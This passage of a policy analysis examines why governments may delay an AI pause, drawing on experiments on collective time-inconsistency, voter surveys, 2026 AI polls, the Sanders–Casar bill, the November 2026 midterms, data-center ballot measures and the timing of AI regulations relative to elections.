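The first section's two citizens, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, show how a government can be present-biased without elections. Suppose the government weighs their interests equally and considers a pause from which each citizen loses 10 when it starts and gains 13 one term later. If the pause starts now, the gain is worth 11.7 to the patient citizen and 7.8 to the impatient one. Together that is 19.5, less than their combined loss of 20, so the government refuses.

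Now suppose the government considers the same pause one term ahead. Valued today, the cost is 9 to the patient citizen and 6 to the impatient one, or 15 in total, and the benefit is 10.53 and 4.68, or 15.21. The government therefore plans to pause next term, but will change its mind when that term comes. The patient citizen always favors the pause and the impatient one always opposes it, but the patient citizen's valuation counts for more when the cost and the benefit are both distant.

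Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that a group whose members discount the future at constant but different rates cannot avoid time-inconsistent choices by finding a better way to combine their preferences. If the group prefers one plan to another whenever all its members do, its choices must be inconsistent over time unless it simply follows one member. If it adds up its members' interests, giving weight to at least two who discount differently, the inconsistency takes the form of present bias.

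Jackson and Yariv show that if a group adopts a constant discount rate between those of its members as a compromise, it can reject a plan that all of them want. Suppose a group has two members, one who cares only about today and one who cares equally about every period. A plan that gains 1 today, loses 6 in the next period and gains 6 in the one after is worth 1 to each of them. But a group that discounts by half each period values the plan at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it rejects the plan.

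Voting does not solve the problem either. Suppose there is also a third member who discounts by half each period, and a second plan that gains 2, loses 6 and then gains 3. One majority prefers the first plan over doing nothing, another prefers the second plan over the first, and a third prefers doing nothing over the second plan. The group could keep switching among the three options without learning anything new, and the order of the votes would decide the outcome.

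This source of present bias belongs to the third route to a short horizon, in which the bias comes from citizens rather than from the threat of defeat. The bias is fairly weak with the two citizens above. The government approves a pause one term ahead and then refuses it only if the benefit is between 12.8 and 13.3, compared with 11.8 to 15.7 when b = 0.75 and d = 0.85. The effect is stronger when the government plans further ahead, because it will approve some pauses with smaller benefits.

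#### Choosing for other people

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people who choose for a group show present bias. Each of 60 subjects at UCLA made 38 choices that decided the pay of other people in the room. Jackson and Yariv assigned each group member a discount factor, so they knew exactly how much that member valued an early or late payment.

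In one choice, the early payment was worth 105, 105 and 80 cents to the three members (290 in total), and the late payment was worth 32, 144 and 80 (256 in total). Moving both payments one period later changed the values to 21, 95 and 80 for the early payment (196 in total) and 6, 130 and 80 for the late one (216 in total), so the late payment now had the larger total. More than a third of subjects switched from the early payment to the late one. Across all the choices that tested consistency, three quarters of the 60 subjects showed present bias and only one was consistent.

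The subjects in this experiment did not have to wait for money. They usually saw the payments converted into present values, with no dates, and may not have realized that two choices were the same plan at different times. In other sessions, they saw the payments period by period and chose in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows that people who weigh the interests of others make inconsistent choices, as the theorem implies, but not that a government which noticed its own inconsistency would be unable to keep to its plan.

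Groups that have to agree may be more patient than individuals. *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups* (2021) found that groups of three waited longer for rewards than people deciding alone, because a single member with a lot to gain from waiting could influence the others. A cabinet with one determined advocate of an AI pause might likewise be more patient than its average member.

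### Impatience and doubt among voters

Surveys can test more directly whether voters dislike waiting. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews ran an experiment with a nationally representative online sample of Americans to test how the timing of a policy's consequences affects support for it. In the published article, *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012), they report that people gave significantly less weight to later benefits, largely because they were unsure what would happen in the long run. Many doubted that politicians would keep long-term promises.

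In another study in 2017, Jacobs and Matthews varied which institution would carry out a long-term investment. Support was higher when people trusted the institution more and when rules prevented politicians from spending the money on something else.

Doubt and present bias can lead voters to give the same survey answer about an immediate pause but different answers about a later one. Suppose a voter with d = 0.85 and no present bias thinks a pause would bring an immediate loss of 10 and a 75 percent chance of a benefit of 13 one term later. The benefit is then worth 0.75 × 0.85 × 13 = 8.29, so the voter rejects the pause, as would a voter with b = 0.75 who was certain of the benefit. The present-biased voter would support a pause that starts next term, but the doubtful voter would still oppose it, because postponing the pause does not make it more likely to work. Doubt can therefore explain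 opposition to a pause but not repeated promises to begin one later. Doubt also has a different remedy, since the voter would support an immediate pause if a trusted institution raised their confidence above about 90 percent.

Christensen and Rapeli (2021) compared delay with other features of a policy. They showed 830 Finns seven pairs of invented proposals on subjects such as health, education and immigration, with details varied at random, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Proposals with benefits in 5 to 10 years were about as popular as those with benefits within two years. A wait of 20 to 30 years made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, while a large tax increase made them 19 points less likely.

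These results suggest that voters would mind the cost of a pause much more than waiting past the next election for its benefits. Respondents also preferred policies that were more likely to work, as Jacobs and Matthews would expect. But those who trusted politicians were not significantly more willing to wait. Only 87 respondents had high trust, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. A proposal also lost about 6 points if experts supported it and politicians were skeptical, or the reverse, so such disagreement would be a handicap for a pause.

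#### Dividing a disaster budget

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and helping victims afterwards. Respondents who received no extra information gave an average of $44.4 million to preparedness. The researchers told another group, chosen at random, that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average by $5.25 million, to just under half the budget. Describing the relief that government could provide made no significant difference.

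The most patient respondents gave only about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. Information about what works therefore had more than twice the effect of patience, although the researchers could randomly assign information but only measure patience. People who had lived through disasters were not clearly more willing to invest in preparedness, which casts some doubt on the hope that a frightening AI incident would by itself produce lasting support for prevention.

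Even respondents given no extra information chose to put 44 percent of the budget into prevention, far more than the US government does. Bechtel and Mannino cite federal data showing that relief spending was about thirty times preparedness spending from 1985 to 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3 percent of the total. The survey was hypothetical, and many people may split any budget near the middle when they know little about the options. Still, it is hard to explain the government's much lower share by voters' impatience.

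A voter's patience may hardly matter for complicated policies. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* compared support for long-term policies with a measure of patience based on how people divide money between earlier and later dates. The measure predicted attitudes toward a local investment with delayed benefits but not toward more complex long-term policies. A pause in AI development is closer to the complex policies because its benefits depend on foreign governments and future research.

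### When a voter's own party is out of power

Losing an election may also change how patient a party's supporters are in their private lives. *Partisan Consumers* (Shelton 2025), a very preliminary draft, reports an experiment with 564 Americans around the 2022 and 2024 elections. Respondents made 45 choices about how to divide money between an earlier and a later gift card, and received up to about $20 from one of them. Shelton used the answers to estimate each person's b and d. People who shared the federal government's politics had less present bias. A one-unit increase in his measure of agreement was associated with a b 0.06 to 0.10 higher, while d hardly changed. The median b was 0.91.

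Shelton suggests that people whose party is out of power feel powerless and less connected to their own future. Using shopping records from about 208,000 households, he estimates that those whose party held both the White House and Congress spent 1.9 percent less each month than those whose party held neither. He had to infer each household's party from details such as age, income and location, and when he tested this method, it misclassified about 44 percent of people.

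Shelton could not randomly assign people to a winning or losing party, and his estimates of b do not control for party itself, so some of the gap may come from lasting differences between Democrats and Republicans. If the effect is real, an incumbent's supporters should be somewhat more willing than the opposition's to give something up now for a later benefit. A change of government would make one side more patient and the other less, with little effect on the electorate as a whole. The turnover models describe a different mechanism, which concerns the party in office rather than voters.

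Politicians are harder to recruit than students or survey panels. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) found that politicians prioritize short-term considerations if they believe citizens want them to. The research on legislators and disaster preparedness suggests that this belief can be mistaken.

### The best-supported route

The risk of losing power has the strongest experimental support of the three routes to a short horizon. When researchers in the committee experiment removed this supposed cause by letting the first majority bind the second, the bias went away. The surveys give much less support to the idea that voters are simply impatient, since voters tolerate waits of 5 to 10 years and respond to evidence that a policy works. Jackson and Yariv's theorem depends only on differences between citizens, not on such impatience, and their subjects' choices fit it. Pandering has had the weakest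 test, because none of these experiments includes a leader who knows more than the voters and needs their approval to stay in office.

The support for the turnover models, however, comes from experiments on borrowing and on committees whose members lost control by chance. Students competing for a few dollars might be more willing to gamble with the future than a president would with a nation's survival. They might also be less selfish than a party with donors and supporters to reward. The committee game had only two periods, so it could not show whether a group would plan a sacrifice and then abandon it. None of the experiments asked people to pay now to reduce a risk from AI, or let one government leave a precaution to a later one that could also put it off.

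## AI policy and AI elections from 2023 to 2026

None of those experiments included questions about AI, but pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about it in the fall of 2026, and the country elected a new Congress that November. By then, governments had adopted enough AI rules that their starting dates could be compared with the election calendar.

### What Americans told pollsters

In a poll of 2,140 American adults taken from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64 percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said the pace was too fast. Eight in ten adults thought the government should give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports these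 results from the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago.

Other polls that fall had similar results, though several had sponsors with a stake in the subject. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything"; 58 percent opposed letting companies build it, and 61 percent expected humans to keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Nearly two thirds of Americans feared that AI could end humanity,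 according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

People who think AI is moving too fast may not be willing to accept economic losses to slow it down, and few of these questions mentioned any downside to slowing it. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reported an earlier poll in which 57 percent of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower AI progress. But people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see slower progress as a downside. A question that mentioned slower economic growth or a fall in the value of retirement savings would have been a harder test of their support.

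### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set up safety rules and reviews. It would also permanently ban two kinds of system: those that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and those that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

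The pause would begin when the bill became law and end when the agency was ready, so neither date is tied to an election. But its length would depend on the administration setting up the agency. A president hostile to the pause could end it early by writing weak rules quickly, while a sympathetic one could prolong it by taking years to write them.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The poll came out on September 10, a week after the sponsors announced the bill and two weeks before they introduced it, so respondents judged a short description and had heard little from opponents. Attaching a financial cost to the bill might have changed some answers. In the Finnish experiment on long-term policies, a large tax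 increase made people 19 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal. A drop of that size would reduce support for the bill from 68 percent to 49 percent, though the two figures measure different things.

Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Its sponsors were in the opposition, and a party out of office can call for a pause knowing that its rival would take most of the blame for the downsides. Politicians who might soon have to carry out a pause were more guarded. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question in August, while midterm candidates from both parties were embracing pauses on data centers.

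### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). They gained seven Senate seats, for a total of at least 54, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to an Associated Press estimate (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

Two weeks later, the AI researcher David Krueger argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters were objecting to AI development itself and that the new Congress should halt it. Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, has his own plan for a pause. He cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favor a pause on AI development, and in which most, including 70 percent of Democrats, support American companies pausing on their own until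 Congress acts. Those polls measure what people want, but not why they voted as they did. From the election itself, he cites two governors' races and a set of local ballot measures.

#### Texas and New Hampshire

Krueger writes that Greg Abbott, the popular Republican governor of Texas, lost to a Democrat who had centered her campaign on a moratorium on building data centers. The Associated Press' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026) confirms the result and reports that she is the first Democrat to win the office since 1990. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that she had called on Abbott to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. After the election, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that she wanted the halt to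 last only until the legislature met in January.

It is unclear whether data centers caused Abbott's defeat. *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes a campaign about whether ordinary Texans had shared in the state's prosperity. The political scientist Calvin Jillson told Radcliffe that Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong "except to be a visible member of Team Red". Democrats also won the Texas Senate race that night, along with Republican-held seats in other states. Abbott had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to a Democratic adviser quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

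Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican, announced in September that she would seek a moratorium on AI data centers, and she then won reelection (Associated Press, *Republican Kelly Ayotte wins reelection for governor in New Hampshire*, 2026). Krueger calls her a vulnerable incumbent, but *Gov. Kelly Ayotte fends off Cinde Warmington, winning reelection* (Gopalakrishnan, Matherly and Williams, 2026) reports that many Republican voters had expected an easy win. She had 51.1 percent of the vote with counting still under way, so the moratorium proposal may have won her the election, or it may have made no difference.

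Ayotte's change of position is more informative than her margin. She had earlier backed data centers and signed legislation that made them easier to expand, according to the local news site Granite Post (Booth, 2026, *Does Kelly Ayotte still own nearly $1M in data center stock?*). New Hampshire elects its governor every two years, and she announced the moratorium two months before the vote. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more skeptical of data centers before winning another term. These shifts seem to fit the pandering models, in which policy follows opinion as an election approaches, though the governors may also have learned something about electricity prices. Of the three who shifted, two won and one lost.

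#### The ballot measures

Krueger's count of the ballot measures is right. The side opposed to data centers won 40 of 41 local contests. According to Mills, voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

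These communities were not representative of the country. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and 7 in Illinois, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Measures also usually reach the ballot where people are already upset. Some Illinois questions were only advisory. Other Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Polls suggest that opposition to data centers is also common elsewhere. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and a Fox News poll cited by Axios found that 70 percent of voters opposed building one in their community.

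Few people chose a candidate because of AI. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *Democrats capture Congress in sweeping setback for Trump* (Ax, Layne and Lange, 2026) describes exit polls in which half of voters saw the election as a rebuke of the president.

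### A data center ban is not a small AI pause

Krueger could still be right about what motivated the local votes. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless". But voters also had objections that would apply to other heavy industry. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control, while Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. In Texas, where a projected $3.3 billion tax break for data centers coincided with school closures, a local organizer told Ruddock that rural voters had connected the two.

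A town that bans a data center immediately gains quiet, water and perhaps lower electricity bills. It gives up mainly property tax revenue and jobs, some of which would have come in later years. The first section's example of a pause, with a loss of 10 now and a gain of 13 a term later, can therefore also describe allowing a data center. Suppose the town would lose 10 this term from construction and higher bills, and gain tax revenue worth 13 next term. Voters with d = 0.85 and no present bias value the revenue at 11.05 and approve the project, while voters with the same d and a present-bias factor of 0.75 value it at 8.29 and vote for the ban.

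Support for a ban can thus come from impatience as easily as from foresight. Real projects are more complicated, since construction jobs come early and the noise lasts for years. But the example shows why a vote against a data center is weak evidence that a voter would accept a national slowdown for later safety. The town's ban also has almost no effect on AI development, because the company can build elsewhere.

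In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to join the two causes by proposing a national moratorium on data center construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the moratorium as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. If it passed, existing data centers could still train stronger models. Krueger thinks that a moratorium on construction isn't enough and that governments should control the chips.

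### Are voters impatient for AI?

If voters were impatient and expected large benefits from AI, they would want those benefits sooner, but only 8 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too slowly. These numbers make it hard to argue that politicians have left AI alone because the public demanded speed.

The polls don't show that voters are patient, either. Many people who want AI to slow down expect to benefit from a slowdown soon. Younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, that they worried about careers they were just beginning. A worker who fears losing a job next year could be very impatient and still want a pause, because it would bring a benefit within the current term. The earlier examples assumed that a pause has immediate drawbacks and distant benefits, which fits the danger of losing control of AI but not the fear of unemployment.

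If a pause is popular, an incumbent who panders should support one, even without believing that AI is dangerous. But most governors and members of Congress who changed position before the midterms did so on data centers instead. Voters' low prioritization of AI helps explain this, since it came last of 13 issues in both the Bores group's poll and Buchanan's. Suppose 1 percent of voters decide on AI and 40 percent on the economy. If a pause won over all the AI voters but slower growth drove away one in forty of the economy voters, the incumbent would lose as many votes as they gained. This calculation is crude and combines figures from different polls, but it shows how a measure with 68 percent support could still look risky to an incumbent.

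Distrust of politicians may also hold back support. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. In the surveys on long-term policy, doubt that politicians would deliver led people to discount later benefits more than dislike of waiting did. A voter with such doubts could agree that AI is moving too fast but give no credit to a government that slowed it.

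### When the burdens begin

Governments that want to avoid political damage from a precaution can adopt it before an election and delay its requirements until afterwards. The table compares the dates of several measures. Most require companies to report on their systems, publish safety plans or hire auditors, and none is an AI pause.

| Measure | Adopted | Burden begins | Signer's next election or limit | Starts after it? |
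|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's AI order | October 2023 | January 2024 | Election, November 2024 | No |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Spring 2024 | August 2025 | European Parliament election, June 2024 | Yes |
| Biden's rule on AI chip exports | January 2025 | May 2025 | Left office that month | Yes |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Governor Newsom cannot run again; term ends January 2027 | No |
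| EU postponement of duties on high-risk systems | Proposed November 2025 | As late as December 2027, instead of August 2026 | European Parliament election, June 2029 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Governor Hochul, November 2026 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties | July 2026 | January 2027 | Governor Pritzker, November 2026 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, independent audits | July 2026 | 2028 | Governor Pritzker, November 2026 | Yes |
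| White House accord | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | Midterms, November 2026; President Trump's term ends January 2029 | After the midterms, but within his term |

#### The state laws

New York's law is the best candidate for deferral past an election. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the duties would have begun in March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. Before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that moved the start to January 1, 2027, two months after she faced re-election. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

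The date may not have been chosen with the election in mind. The changes also gave New York a new office to oversee the companies, and setting one up takes time. The political risk was also small, because the largest developers already had to publish similar frameworks in California and voters would hardly have noticed the burden. If Hochul was trying to avoid angering anyone before the election, it was more likely the companies than the public.

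Illinois also delayed its duties until January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's annual audit requirement for large AI developers as the first in any state. The audits start in 2028, after the November 2026 election but in the middle of the term that Governor JB Pritzker was seeking. That timing does not fit a plan to leave the burden to a successor, which would have meant starting the audits in 2031.

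The calendar also explains some of the pattern. State laws often take effect on January 1, and most states elect their governors in November of even-numbered years. A law signed in the summer of an election year will therefore usually take effect after the vote, whatever the motive. New York's and Illinois's laws also straddle the same election, so they are closer to one example of the pattern than two.

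California is the clearest exception. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its duties began three months later, when he had a full year left in his final term. He had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the same subject, in September 2024. He faced the same term limit both times, so it cannot explain why he rejected one bill and signed the other. The content of the bills is a likelier reason, and perhaps so are his prospects in national politics.

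#### Brussels and Washington

The European Union adopted its AI Act in the spring of 2024, just before the European Parliament election, and delayed nearly all the duties until afterwards. But long transitions are normal in the EU, whose data protection law began to apply two years after its adoption. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The new date of December 2027 is still a year and a half before the next European election. It falls after France's 2027 presidential election, but almost any postponement will span an election in at least one of the 27 member countries.

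AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026, five weeks before the midterms. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

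These deadlines let the president announce an agreement before the election and schedule the work for afterward. But they fall almost two years before the end of his term, so he has not left the burden to a successor. Three or four months is also a short time to hire an auditor, and because the promise is voluntary and costs the economy almost nothing, he had little burden to postpone.

The record supports one of the predictions fairly well, that governments would adopt preparations that demand little of them before accepting a pause. Reporting dangerous abilities is one of the measures Barnett recommended as groundwork. But this prediction is easy to meet, since governments that reject a pause on its merits might adopt the same measures.

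### The order that a new president rescinded

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The reporting began early in 2024, an election year. The two-party model predicts that even a government that might lose the next election will not delay a precaution that imposes so little burden.

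The order lasted less than 15 months. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The president had changed, but no new finding about the danger of AI had emerged between the end of one policy and the start of the next.

A cautious incumbent facing an incautious rival should prefer measures that are hard to undo, and executive orders are among the easiest to undo. Biden had few alternatives because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. In his last week in office, his administration issued a rule limiting where companies could export advanced AI chips, with compliance due in May 2025. The rule fits the prediction that a departing government will be most willing to prepare precautions when the political damage would come later. It also fits the less flattering idea that such a government leaves the burden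 to its successor. Two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

Krueger and his coauthors propose a plan that would make a pause harder to reverse. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead build chips that can only run approved models. A later government could repeal the law in a day, but it would then have to wait for factories to produce new training chips. This reduces the risk that a successor will cancel the benefits of a pause after a cautious government has accepted its drawbacks. It may also increase opposition before adoption, since a party that expects to want the chips later will fight harder to keep them.

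Some of the precautions in Biden's order survived elsewhere. California's SB 53, like the order, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump himself accepted voluntary outside checks 20 months after rescinding the order. His change followed a shift in public opinion, as we would expect if he were pandering to voters, but it also followed serious cyberattacks and warnings from industry leaders, so he may have been responding to evidence.

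### A president who cannot run again

Trump cannot seek another term, so he should be a useful case for studying turnover. In the simplest turnover model, a departing leader who does not care what happens afterwards is the least willing to impose a costly pause. A president who cares about his party behaves more like a leader whose own chance of staying in office equals the party's chance of winning in 2028.

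The signaling model of Bonfiglioli and Gancia suggests the opposite, since Trump no longer has to impress voters on his own behalf. He did have one more national election to consider, the November 3 midterms, because his party's seats in Congress were at stake. By this reasoning, he should have become freer to impose a pause after that date.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, a final-term president is free to follow his own judgment, so the model does not predict which direction policy will take. Trump has called the warnings about AI exaggerated, and only 31 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how he was handling AI. His refusal to pause is what the model implies for a leader who disagrees with the public and needs no more votes.

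The turnover model also implies that he would not act, so his inaction is consistent with both explanations. The model would gain support if he came to accept that the danger was large and still left the pause to the next president, and it would lose some if he paused even though doing so hurt his party.

Votes on AI in the new Congress will also be hard to interpret, because members who expect a veto can vote for a pause without expecting to live with its consequences. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one", but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats are about 35 votes short in the House and 13 short in the Senate.

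### Other reasons for delay

Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties in the midterms. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, lost his race for Congress. Politicians who saw this might postpone imposing burdens on AI companies until after an election even if they did not fear voters. Industry money could therefore produce the same policy timing that the electoral models predict.

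Rivalry with China can explain why Washington has not paused AI development, but not why New York chose January 2027 over March 2026. A country in a race may refuse to slow down even if its government expects to hold office for decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive races and coordination failures among the forces that make every kind of AI risk worse. Some Democrats opposed the March moratorium, including Senator John Fetterman, who called it "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*.

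A government that sincerely rejects a pause on its merits can also be expected to resist binding its successors to one, and Trump's repeal of Biden's order fits this. A government that wanted a pause but did not want to bear the burden itself might have committed a later government to one, but no measure in the table does so.

Companies need months to write safety plans, and regulators need time to hire staff. This explains gaps like California's three months and the EU's postponement well. It explains New York's extra nine months less well, because the same companies were already complying with a similar law.

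These explanations can all be true at once, and nobody outside a governor's office knows how dangerous the governor thinks AI is. There are also very few cases. Suppose a state law has an 80 percent chance of starting after the signer's next election or departure if governors deliberately defer, and a 50 percent chance from ordinary calendars alone. The New York and Illinois laws started afterwards and California's did not. The chance of that result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent, if governors defer deliberately and 12.5 percent if they don't, so these three cases provide almost no evidence either way.

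The table also leaves out the most important kind of case, in which fear of losing office stops a government from imposing an AI pause. Any such case would have no signing or starting date to compare with an election date. The table contains only measures that governments adopted or formally proposed, and all of them impose a much smaller burden than a halt to training would.
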